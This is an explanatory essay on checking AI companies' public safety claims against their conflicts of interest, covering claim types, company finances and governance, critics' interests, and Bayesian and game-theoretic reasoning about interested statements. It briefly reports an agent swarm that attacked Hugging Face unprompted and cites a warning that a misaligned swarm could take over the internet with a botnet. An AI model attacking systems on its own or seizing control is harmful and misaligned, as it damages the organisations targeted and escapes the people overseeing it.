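# Conflicts of interest in AI companies' public safety claims, and how to check the claims

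## Safety claims and conflicts of interest: what the words mean

The companies that build the most capable AI systems are also a main source of what the public knows about those systems' dangers. They publish test results, risk reports, promises and proposals for laws while they raise money, compete for customers, lobby over regulation and sell to governments. In September 2026 the heads of two of these companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and Sam Altman of OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), warned that systems like their own could endanger humanity. Garance Burke of the Associated Press asked what they had to gain, in an article that ABC News ran as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

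Both companies may have had a lot to gain from their warnings, since they were preparing to sell shares to the public. But that doesn't settle whether the warnings are true, and most readers can't settle it by examining the models either. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They also think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework". So readers judge a statement partly by its speaker, and to do that fairly it helps to know what kind of statement it is and what a conflict of interest does and doesn't imply.

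### Four kinds of safety claim

A safety claim is a public statement about how dangerous or safe an AI system is, what its maker does to keep it safe, or what rules should apply to AI makers. It can be a warning, a reassurance, a commitment or a policy position, and the distinction matters because different evidence counts against each.

A warning is a claim that a system, or the technology as a whole, is dangerous. Amodei (2026) gave one in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Earlier that summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) had attacked Hugging Face, an AI startup, without being asked to. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that was just as misaligned (as ready to pursue aims its makers never gave it) could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

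Testing whether AI agents have the ability Amodei described would be a better check on his warning than waiting to see whether a takeover happens by September 2027. He wrote that such a swarm "could be capable" of the takeover, which is weaker than predicting one. He also wanted companies to slow down in response, and if they do, the conditions behind the warning no longer hold. If evaluators had by then set teams of the strongest agents against realistic, defended networks, and the agents could not seize them and keep control, the warning would have been wrong, at least about the timing.

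Many warnings are hard to test. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) quotes a personal essay by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, in which he wrote that a loss of control event is "entirely possible if we do not act". The warning has no date and applies only if people do not act, so it is hard to name any observation that would count against it. It may well be true, but it can't help establish whether Ball's predictions are reliable.

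A reassurance is a claim that a system is safe enough or under control. In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers reported that they had used a model called Claude Mythos Preview to find better attacks on two cryptographic algorithms. One was HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. The other was a version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, with fewer rounds of scrambling than the standard version. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) includes the reassurance that the advances "do not currently affect any production systems". A single counterexample would disprove this claim, such as a bank or messaging service that relied on HAWK at the time and was weakened by the attack.

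Statements that a risk is "low" are harder to pin down. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report included a section on the dangers of automating AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, checked that section with access to a private version and other non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. It also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. A reader who asked only whether the risk was low would have missed this second finding, which is arguably more useful for judging the next model.

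A commitment is a public promise about future safety conduct. In his essay, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access", whether or not its competitors did the same. Readers can't judge a commitment on the day it is made, because it is broken only later, if the time passes without the action or the action falls short of the promise. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started to give such access to a METR team. The essay had also said that the evaluators would verify adherence to safety practices, report incidents and look at how the company trains its models as well as at the finished product, and only months of practice can show whether they do. Altman's reply was much less specific. According to AP's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety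 measures* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI would commit to one of the proposals and "have more to share soon".

A policy position is a public statement about what rules AI companies should be under. Amodei's essay also takes one, calling on governments to make other frontier companies (those with the most capable models) match Anthropic's commitment. No experiment can refute a statement about what governments ought to do, but its factual premise would be wrong if embedded evaluators turned out to be unable to verify much. The implied claim that the company really wants the rule could also be false, and public records can help check it. An analysis by the California State Assembly of Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on transparency for frontier developers, names Anthropic among the bill's supporters. If the company had praised transparency laws in public but fought this one in Sacramento, its stated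 position would have looked false. However, the analysis also lists changes that softened the bill, including a cut in the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and the list of supporters doesn't show which changes each supporter wanted.

Real announcements mix these kinds of claim. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that, at the start of September 2026, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would at first get its most powerful cybersecurity abilities. The statement about the threshold is a warning, while the restriction is a commitment that also implies a reassurance that restricting access is enough. Each part needs its own check, preferably against the original wording, because news reports can omit conditions. The AP account of Amodei's warning included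 the six to twelve months but left out the condition that the swarm would be as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face.

### What a conflict of interest is

The clearest work on the term "conflict of interest" comes from medicine, where drug companies give presents to doctors and pay for research on their own products. Later writers built on the definition that Dennis Thompson of Harvard University set out in *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (Spevick, 2003) quotes Thompson as defining a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as financial gain, tends to unduly influence a professional's judgement about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research.

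The primary interest is whatever the speaker's role obliges them to put first. The secondary interest is usually not shameful, and Thompson (2004), in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine*, remarks that it may even be a necessary and desirable part of professional practice. A company, for example, has to earn money to exist. A secondary interest has undue influence when it weighs more in the judgement than it should. Money is the easiest secondary interest to measure, but there are others. A US Institute of Medicine committee, in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, adds professional advancement, recognition and favours to friends or colleagues. In AI, the list would also include the prestige of building the strongest model first and a reputation as the careful company.

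The committee also changed the definition slightly. Thompson had written that judgement "tends to be" unduly influenced, while the committee referred to circumstances that create a risk of undue influence. Finding a conflict therefore doesn't require showing that the influence took place, and it is a judgement about the person's situation, not their character.

People who are told they have a conflict of interest often answer that they would never let money sway them. The committee replies that outsiders usually have no reliable way to find out a person's motives, and that the motives behind an institution's decisions are even harder to discern. Others ask to be judged on their decisions, not their finances. But many of the people a decision affects can't judge it, and those who can may be able to do so only after the damage is done. Both replies apply to AI companies, though the second has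 an exception. Any competent cryptographer can work through the attack on HAWK, and when outsiders can test a claim that directly, the speaker's interests matter much less.

The medical account doesn't fit companies perfectly. A doctor's professional duties put the patient first, whereas a company's managers also answer to investors. The comparison is still fair because AI companies ask for the same kind of trust. Amodei writes that Anthropic has "tried to prioritize caution over speed and prudence over profit", which is Thompson's ranking of interests, and a reader can hold the company to it. The remedy for a doctor's conflict is harder to apply to a company. A doctor who owns shares in a drug maker can sell them or leave the decision to a colleague. Anthropic can leave the assessment of Claude to someone without a stake in it only if it first gives that person access.

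The committee distinguishes conflicts of interest from conflicts of obligation, in which two duties clash, as when a doctor must keep a patient's contagious disease confidential and also protect the people around that patient. An AI company faces a conflict of obligation when evidence that would inform the public would also help an attacker. But withholding evidence can also be good for business. Anthropic gives both reasons for withholding information: some of it could be useful to malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. It discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that the company described its aim as removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".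 Keeping such information from rivals may slow a dangerous race, but it also protects a company's lead, and an outsider can't tell which consideration led to the redactions.

A speaker with a conflict of interest can still be sincere and correct. Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the risk from its July models low, but METR reviewed the private data and agreed.

### Lying, self-deception and selection

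A lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false. A conflict of interest can give someone a motive to lie, but proof that they did has to come from elsewhere, such as an internal message that contradicts the public statement. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so the exemption doesn't cover an executive who sincerely believes an unreasonable claim, even though the executive isn't lying.

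That executive may have deceived himself. In self-deception, the speaker believes the claim, but partly because it is convenient. The National Academies committee cites social science research suggesting that people can be influenced without being aware of it, and that even small gifts may sway decisions. Internal emails won't expose self-deception, because the speaker says the same thing in private as in public, but uneven standards of evidence might. If a company wants overwhelming evidence before it announces a danger that would delay a launch, but accepts one striking demonstration when the danger makes its product look powerful, something other than the evidence is influencing its judgment.

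Selection can bias a company's views even if nobody there changes their mind. People who already think that AI is dangerous, and that careful people should be the ones to build it, are the most likely to apply to a company with that mission. Amodei says he has worked on AI for twelve years because he believes in its benefits. That is longer than Anthropic has existed, so an Anthropic salary can't have produced the belief. Anthropic's staff are still a poor sample of informed opinion, because most people who thought the project reckless or pointless never joined, and some who came to think so have left. Joe Benton, who quit an Anthropic safety team in 2026, wrote that many safety researchers he knows at AI companies "want to do what is right for the world" but feel that their companies are trapped in a race, AP reported. Because of this selection, agreement among a thousand employees is weaker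 evidence than agreement among a thousand strangers. The same is true of agreement among the staff of a campaign group against AI or an evaluation nonprofit.

### The documents and bodies that recur

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a model, describing the model's abilities, risks and tests. In California, it can also serve as the transparency report that the law requires with each new frontier model. A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities trigger which safeguards. Senate Bill 53 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish one and comply with it. A prospectus is the document a company must give investors before it sells shares to the public. In the United States, it is part of a filing called Form S-1.

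A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or practices. The developer can still influence how the evaluator's findings are worded. METR (2026) says that it drafted the summary of its findings in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, that Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and that METR approved the final version.

The AISI is the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced models. Its American counterpart is CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. ABC News describes CAISI as a little-known federal agency that President Joe Biden created in 2023 and that already evaluates some companies' models under President Donald Trump.

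### The order of the checks

After sorting a claim and noting the conflict of interest, a reader can ask what the speaker stands to gain or lose, how much a statement from an interested party should change the reader's mind, and whether the facts fit the popular theory that warnings are marketing. The next step is to compare the statement with what the company says and does before other audiences, through its lobbying, political spending, stock-market filings and court documents, and with its later conduct. The reader can then turn to other witnesses, starting with who tested the model, who paid them and whether they were free to publish. Governments may add evidence, but a government can be customer, tester and promoter at once. Employees and former employees are also worth hearing, though they have interests of their own. Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the cryptography findings,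 is a good case for trying all these checks in order.

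## Listing what each speaker stands to gain or lose

The best time to list a speaker's interests is before reading what they said, because afterward some motive always seems to explain it. A reader can dismiss Anthropic's claim that a model is dangerous as advertising, or its claim that the same model is safe as an attempt to protect sales. An explanation that works equally well for both statements gives the reader no information about either. Someone who makes the list in advance has to guess what the company would find it convenient to say, and can then check whether the actual statement differs.

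Eight interests cover most of what an AI company has at stake.

| Interest | Reason to warn | Reason to reassure or stay silent | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | A model that could do great harm sounds capable | Customers avoid products that may misbehave | Business customers |
| Fundraising | Huge risks imply a huge technology, and huge returns | Investors fear delays, bans and lawsuits | Private investors |
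| Share price | Warnings about the whole field can make a careful company look like the safer bet | Bad news about the company's own product can lower the price | Shareholders |
| Hiring | Researchers who worry about AI want colleagues who share the worry | Staff may leave a company that admits to recklessness | Researchers |
| Regulation | A rich company may gain from rules that its rivals can't afford to follow | Warnings invite rules that delay its own products | Lawmakers |
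| Legal liability | Disclosing a risk early can be a defence later | An admission can become evidence in court | Courts, insurers |
| Government contracts | Officials want powerful tools, and want to keep them from adversaries | Agencies want suppliers they can rely on | Defence and security officials |
| Standing against rivals | A warning can mark the speaker out as responsible, or slow a competitor | Admitting a failure gives competitors an opening | Press, customers |

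Any interest can give a speaker reasons both to make a claim and to avoid making it. Suppose a company announces that its new model can break into corporate networks. A bank's security team may want the model for testing its own defences. But the bank's insurer may raise the premium, its lawyers may ask who would be liable if the model attacked the wrong network, and a regulator may ask why the model is on sale at all. It is therefore too simple to say that AI companies profit from fear, or that no company would frighten its own customers.

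An AI company's reasons to warn the public mostly apply to general warnings, about AI as a whole or about what a powerful model could do in the wrong hands. Its reasons to stay silent mostly apply to its own failures, such as a safeguard that didn't work, so a detailed admission of failure is usually more surprising than a general warning.

Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei said there was a "gigantic difference" between how AI will go if people pay little attention to safety and how it will go if they are obsessed with it. Lawmakers could take this as a warning, but it could also give shareholders a reason to prefer Anthropic to its rivals.

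### Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026

Reports of how much Anthropic raised in November 2026 differ because they include different share sales and deductions. *Anthropic raises $81bn in record IPO* (Irish Times, 2026) gives $81 billion, the figure when the company set the price at $83 a share, which valued it at $1.5 trillion. The banks running the sale then used an option to buy more shares, bringing the public sale to $93.5 billion. Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately. Anthropic (2026) put the total at about $119.5 billion before fees. Some of that went to existing shareholders who sold shares, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expects to keep about $117 billion.

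Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, fourteen times the figure for a year earlier (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). In the third quarter alone it was $16.8 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The operating loss for the first nine months of the year was only about $1.3 billion. The reported net loss for the same period, $104 billion, makes the company look desperate for money, but the research firm Sacra attributes $94 billion of it to non-cash changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments.

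The computing bills are a more serious pressure. Tully counted seven contracts in the October filing, worth $630 billion in total, and Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of that amount. Zinner, working from the final prospectus, puts all commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Sacra's figures imply revenue of about $35 billion over the previous twelve months, so the coming year's bills are around twice the past year's sales. Anthropic has the cash to pay them, but in the longer run it needs sales to keep growing, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that its customers can leave at any time.

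This gives Anthropic a strong reason to oppose anything that cuts demand for AI. Amodei's call to slow down may cost the company less than it seems to, because if every company slowed the development of new models, Anthropic could keep selling its existing ones with less fear that a rival would overtake it. Its interests fit a call for everyone to slow down much better than a unilateral pause, which would cost it far more and which Mowshowitz reads the filing as ruling out.

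Anthropic's seven founders also have personal stakes. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each owns about 240 million shares. At the offer price, each holding is worth about $20 billion. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and $88.91 on their second, so each holding lost about $2 billion between the two closes. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. This reduces their financial interest but doesn't remove it, because the remaining fifth is worth about $4 billion each, and someone who plans to give a fortune away may still care how large it is.

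OpenAI raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion, according to *Anthropic confidentially files draft S-1 with SEC* (2026). In September it sought another $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors showed less interest than it expected, so it cut its targets to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) described $11 billion of new money in early November. OpenAI has filed confidentially for a listing, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, so the public can't yet compare its accounts with Anthropic's.

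| Interest | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | Five customers bring in about 25% of revenue: strong push to reassure large businesses | Also needs to reassure businesses, but has published no comparable accounts |
| Fundraising | About $117 billion in new cash: weaker push than before November | Still seeking money at a reduced valuation: strong push to impress investors and avoid bad news |
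| Share price | Trading daily since 19 November: push to keep quiet about its own failures | Listing due in the first half of 2027: push to avoid anything that delays it again |
| Legal liability | Shareholders can sue over misleading statements: push to disclose risks in filings | The same push will grow as it prepares its prospectus |
| Standing against rivals | Lost ground to OpenAI in the third quarter, in Mowshowitz's view: push towards a joint slowdown, against pausing alone | Gained ground: push to keep going |

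The directions in the table are judgements, and a reader could reasonably disagree with some. They also go out of date. When Amodei published his warning in September, Anthropic was about to raise money from the public, and by December it had raised it. Hiring, regulation and government contracts also matter to both companies, but a reader has to look for them in lobbying records, contract notices and accounts by former staff.

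### What the ownership structures can restrain

Both companies say their legal structure keeps these interests in check. Each is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

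Anthropic's legal form gives its directors some useful legal room to hold back a profitable model, but it doesn't tell them how to weigh profit against the public interest. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the form permits directors to consider the public without making them directly accountable to it.

Anthropic created the trust named in that title to fill the gap. The trust has places for five trustees, who are meant to have no financial stake in the company and can elect and remove four of its seven directors. Outside investors have much less say. One share, owned by the founders' joint company, carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, but their shares carry no general votes. An investor who wanted Anthropic to release a risky model sooner would find it very hard to force the decision by voting.

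The structure does much less to protect the public from Anthropic's own managers. The founders' share is enough to elect the other three directors. According to Zinner and a Reuters report, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, existing trustees choose new ones after notifying a board committee that includes Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks like a good governance body but "not an AI safety body".

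It is hard to check how true that is. The pseudonymous forum post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, LessWrong, October 2026) points out that the trust's governing agreement isn't public.

The trustees' power over individual decisions is also unclear. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes an original design that gave them advance notice of certain important board actions, but notice did not by itself let them block those actions. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, said he hadn't seen any explicit requirement for managers to defer to the board on questions such as releasing a dangerous model.

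OpenAI's overseers have clearer power to stop a release but a larger financial interest in the company. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and removes every director of the commercial company. The foundation's safety committee can halt a release even when a model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. But the foundation also owns 26% of the business, a stake worth about $325 billion at the valuation OpenAI was seeking, and many of its directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that in such a position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, which reduces the conflict where it matters most, in decisions about halting a release.

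OpenAI's history is a reason not to rely too heavily on formal powers. In November 2023 its board fired Altman. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and four days later OpenAI brought him back, while most of the directors who had removed him left. The episode showed that a board with the legal power to remove a chief executive may be unable to make the removal last. It didn't test whether a board can stop a dangerous model, because an independent review found that the cause was a breakdown in trust and not a concern about safety. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has not yet faced a comparable public test.

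Contracts can also restrain a company in ways that voting rights don't show. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, has offered to lend it money for some of the payments, and bought about $1 billion of its shares in November. Suppliers have contractual rights over when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay. Zinner rightly adds that having these rights doesn't mean any supplier has used them to press for anything.

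### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind develops the Gemini models inside Google, so it doesn't need to seek its own investors. But Google's interests are still among the most complicated. It competes with Anthropic, sells it computing capacity, and invested another $10 billion in it in November. Google's stake was worth about $200 billion at the offer price. A scandal about Claude might win customers for Gemini but damage one of Google's largest investments. When a Google executive defends or criticises Anthropic, a reader can ask which of these interests the remark serves, though often there will be no clear answer.

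Meta was considering a record $95 billion share sale in October 2026 to pay for its AI expansion, according to KSL. That gives it a reason to tell investors that AI will be enormously profitable and that its dangers are manageable. Mark Zuckerberg controls the company through shares with extra votes, so his personal convictions matter more than an ordinary chief executive's would.

Elon Musk has conflicting interests in Anthropic's success. His company xAI competes with Anthropic and with OpenAI, which he co-founded and later left, so he gains from doubts about Claude. But his rocket company SpaceX rents a data centre in Memphis to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, so he also gains when Anthropic can pay the rent and wants more space. The contract runs to May 2029, though either side can end it with 90 days' notice.

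### The critics' own interests

People who dispute the companies' warnings also have interests. Chip makers sell to nearly every AI developer, so a slowdown would hurt them, which gives them a reason to call the warnings exaggerated. But Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of TSMC all bought shares in Anthropic's private sale. If they thought Amodei's warnings were mainly good marketing, they would now profit from it as shareholders.

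Developers of open-weight models publish their models' numerical parameters so that anyone can download and run them. They can't withdraw a model after release or monitor how people use it, and a law requiring either would threaten this way of releasing models. They therefore have reason to play down risks that call for such control, and to stress the danger of a few large companies controlling AI, because they offer openness as the solution.

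David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to shape regulation in its own favour. Venture capitalists make money when young companies grow, and safety rules can raise those companies' costs. Sacks also had a political interest in defending an administration that favoured light regulation. His ethics disclosures help show how strong his financial interest was, because that depended on what he and his firm, Craft Ventures, owned at the time.

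Founders of rival companies gain when the leading companies look dishonest or mistaken. Yann LeCun left Meta to start a company that pursues a different approach to AI, so he now benefits if people believe that today's leading systems are a dead end. He had dismissed fears of human extinction from AI for years before starting the company. As with Amodei's belief in AI's benefits, the interest can't have created the opinion, but it may make the opinion harder to give up.

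Companies that sell cybersecurity products can also have a reason to exaggerate or play down what a new AI model can do. Frightening reports about AI hackers help them sell defences and upgrades, unless customers conclude that an AI model could do the vendor's job. A vendor that calls a new model overhyped may therefore be protecting its product.

Non-profits depend on donors, and in this field many donors have money in AI companies. Anthropic's new Public Benefit Fund, staff pledges and company matches could provide $156 billion for philanthropy, according to Inquisitr. A safety charity that hopes for some of this money has a reason to go easy on Anthropic, but also a reason to keep emphasising the dangers that made the donors care about safety. Since much of the money is in Anthropic shares, the charity would also gain from the company's commercial success. A campaign group that wants to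 shut the companies down is unlikely to receive this money, but its own supporters may expect alarming news, so they are worth checking too.

### What an interest can't show

Nearly everyone who knows much about AI has something at stake. If readers dismissed every claim from someone with an interest, they would have to dismiss both the warnings and the claims that those warnings are hype. They would be left with speakers who have no stake partly because they know little about AI.

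The size of a financial interest is also a poor measure of its influence. A founder with $20 billion in shares may care more about being proved right than about the money, and an analyst with no shares may have built a reputation on one prediction. A table made up mostly of financial figures will therefore give too much weight to money.

A speaker's interests can help a reader decide what to check. For example, Anthropic's computing contracts give it a reason to resist any slowdown that cuts demand. A reader who doubts Amodei's call for a slowdown can check whether the company lobbies for binding limits, and whether it keeps ordering computing capacity that it could use only if nobody slows down.

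## Deciding how far an interested statement should change your mind

A company's statement about its own model can be evidence even if the company gains by making it. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the company would be to say the same thing if it were false. The reader learns nothing if the company would say it either way, but learns a lot if the company would rarely say it unless it were true, whatever the motive.

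Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, turns this into arithmetic:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 30% means odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The probability equals the odds divided by the odds plus one. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 should raise belief in the claim, and a ratio below 1 should lower it. Paul Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls news "neutral" when it is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, which makes the ratio 1.

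### A worked example

Suppose a company announces that its new model is far better than earlier models at breaking into computer systems. A reader initially thinks this claim is 30% likely to be true (all the numbers here are illustrative). The company would almost certainly announce such an improvement if it were real, so the reader puts the probability of the announcement at 0.95 if the claim is true. But the company also wants to impress investors, and its staff could honestly mistake a modest improvement for a large one, so the reader guesses that the probability would be 0.5 if the claim were false. Dividing 0.95 by 0.5 gives a likelihood ratio of 1.9. Multiplying the reader's initial odds of 0.43 (0.3 divided by 0.7) by this ratio gives new odds of 0.81, which is a probability of about 45%.

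The announcement has made the claim more likely, but the claim is still more likely false than true. Then outside testers, whom the company can't influence, report a result that is eight times as likely if the step change is real as if it isn't. That raises the odds to 6.5 to 1, a probability of about 87%.

The shakiest number here is the 0.5, and it matters a great deal.

| Chance of the announcement if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the announcement | Belief after the outside test too |
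|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 80% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 45% | 87% |
| 0.9 | 1.06 | 31% | 78% |

A reader who trusts the company and one who doesn't are almost 50 percentage points apart after the announcement alone, but less than 20 points apart after the outside test. A good test is valuable partly because it makes the dispute over the company's character less important.

A reader can roughly estimate this number from the company's record by counting its past launches that turned out to be ordinary and checking how many it had announced as breakthroughs. The statement's exact wording also helps. A company can describe almost any new model as "far better at hacking", but it could hardly publish a working attack on a named program if none existed. It could still exaggerate how much of the work the model did.

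A financial motive doesn't refute a company's claim, though critics sometimes treat it as if it does. It only raises the chance that the company would make the claim if it were false. Even if that chance rises to 0.95, the same as if the claim were true, the ratio is 1 and belief stays at 30%. Belief should fall only if the company is more likely to make the announcement when it is false than when it is true. For example, a company with a real breakthrough in hacking might keep it quiet and sell it to an intelligence agency, while a company without one could gain only publicity. A critic who thinks the announcement should lower belief has to argue for something like this, because a share sale alone isn't enough evidence.

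Another mistake is to count the same evidence repeatedly. Suppose the reader sees the announcement and then four news articles that repeat it, and counts all five as evidence with a ratio of 1.9 each. The reader's belief would rise to 91%, higher than the announcement and a real outside test would justify together. Journalists would have covered the announcement whether or not it was true, so each article has a ratio of about 1. An article adds evidence only if the reporter found something out, for example by talking to a tester. The same applies to analysts who all rely on one system card.

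### Reassurances and admissions

Two statements from the same company can deserve very different weight. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a reader gives a 50% chance that a company's safeguards work. The company says they work. It would say so with probability 0.98 if they did and 0.9 if they didn't, since customers expect to hear it and the staff may not have noticed the fault. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.09, so the reader's estimate rises from 50% to 52%.

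Now suppose the company instead admits that the safeguards have failed. Most companies would rather keep a failure quiet, so the reader puts the probability of an admission at only 0.3 if the safeguards failed. A company would very rarely announce a failure that hadn't happened, so the reader puts the probability of an admission at 0.02 if they didn't fail. The ratio is 15, which raises the reader's belief in the failure from 50% to 94%. The rarity of admissions doesn't weaken this evidence, because only the ratio matters.

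The pattern reverses when a statement is missing. If the company omits its routine reassurance, the ratio is 0.02 divided by 0.1, and belief in the safeguards drops from 50% to 17%. If it makes no admission, belief in a failure drops only from 50% to 42%. A reader may therefore learn more when a usual sentence disappears from a system card than when it appears again.

An admission is strong evidence only for the thing admitted. A company that reports one small fault has given little reason to think there were no larger ones.

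### What cheap talk can convey

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that have no direct consequences for the speaker and that the listener can't verify. It can still be informative, depending on what the speaker wants. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a job applicant, Sally, and an employer with one demanding job and one easy job. If Sally would be miserable in a job she couldn't do, she has no reason to lie about her ability, and the employer can just ask her. But if the demanding job pays better and nobody monitors performance closely, she will claim high ability whatever the truth, and the employer will learn nothing from her answer.

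AI companies are usually somewhere in between. A company that sells a hacking model to a bank gains by overstating what the model can do, but only up to a point, because the bank will be angry if it can't do the job. Crawford and Sobel (1982) analyzed this middle ground in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In the simple version that Wolitzky (2024) teaches in *Lecture 4*, an MIT course lecture, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The listener wants to guess it exactly, while the speaker wants the guess to be too high by a small amount, called the bias.

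Only vague claims can be credible here, because if the listener subtracts the bias from a precise claim, the speaker just adds more. With a bias of 0.1, the speaker can credibly say either "low", meaning 0 to 0.3, or "high", meaning 0.3 to 1. The listener then guesses the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. A speaker who knows that the truth is 0.3 would like the listener to guess 0.4, which is halfway between those two guesses, so this speaker doesn't care which message to send. Anyone with a higher number prefers to say "high", and anyone with a lower number prefers to say "low" because "high" would raise the listener's guess too far above the one they want.

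In this version, each range has to be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, so honest messages have to be vaguer when the speaker's and listener's interests are further apart. If the bias is 0.02, there is room for five messages, with widths of 0.04, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.36. If it is 0.25 or more, there is no room for a second message and the speaker can't convey anything.

The uneven widths mean that when a company tends to overstate its AI system's abilities, its modest claims are more precise than its grand ones. "A small improvement" leaves a narrow range of possible abilities, while "extremely powerful" could cover most of the scale. When a company tends to understate risk, its claims of low risk are vaguer than its claims of high risk. This is only a rough guide, because in the model the listener knows the speaker's bias, but a company's bias is hard to measure and may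 change from one audience to the next.

Farrell and Rabin suggest starting from the ordinary meaning of what someone says and then asking, "Why would she want me to think that?" They note that people seem to lie less than game theory predicts, so a reader who assumes the worst may overestimate the chance that an announcement is false. They also show that a listener can always ignore everything a speaker says, which leaves the speaker no reason to be accurate. If the public dismissed every company statement, companies would have one less reason to be truthful.

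Most company statements aren't pure cheap talk, because a false one can lead to a lawsuit, a fine or an embarrassing correction. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum with cheap talk at one end and, at the other, statements that can't be false because the listener can verify them.

### When silence counts as bad news

If buyers can check a seller's statements, the seller's silence can be as informative as a statement. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a box that could hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. The seller can give a minimum or say nothing, but can't lie. Buyers can infer that a seller who says "at least six" has exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven", and that a seller who says nothing has none. The seller's best choice is therefore to reveal the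 true number.

Milgrom reached the same result and added a case closer to a system card, in which the buyer can take in only a few facts. The seller reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. If a company publishes ten of forty comparable safety scores, a reader can treat the weakest published score as an upper limit on the other thirty.

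Selective publication also makes the published results weaker evidence. Suppose the outside test in the worked example comes out positive 80% of the time if the step change is real and 10% of the time if it isn't, which gives the ratio of 8. Now suppose the company commissioned three such tests, with independent errors, and published only the best result. At least one test would come out positive 99% of the time if the step change were real, and 27% of the time if it weren't. The ratio falls to 3.7, and the reader should end up about 75% confident that the step change is real, instead of 87%.

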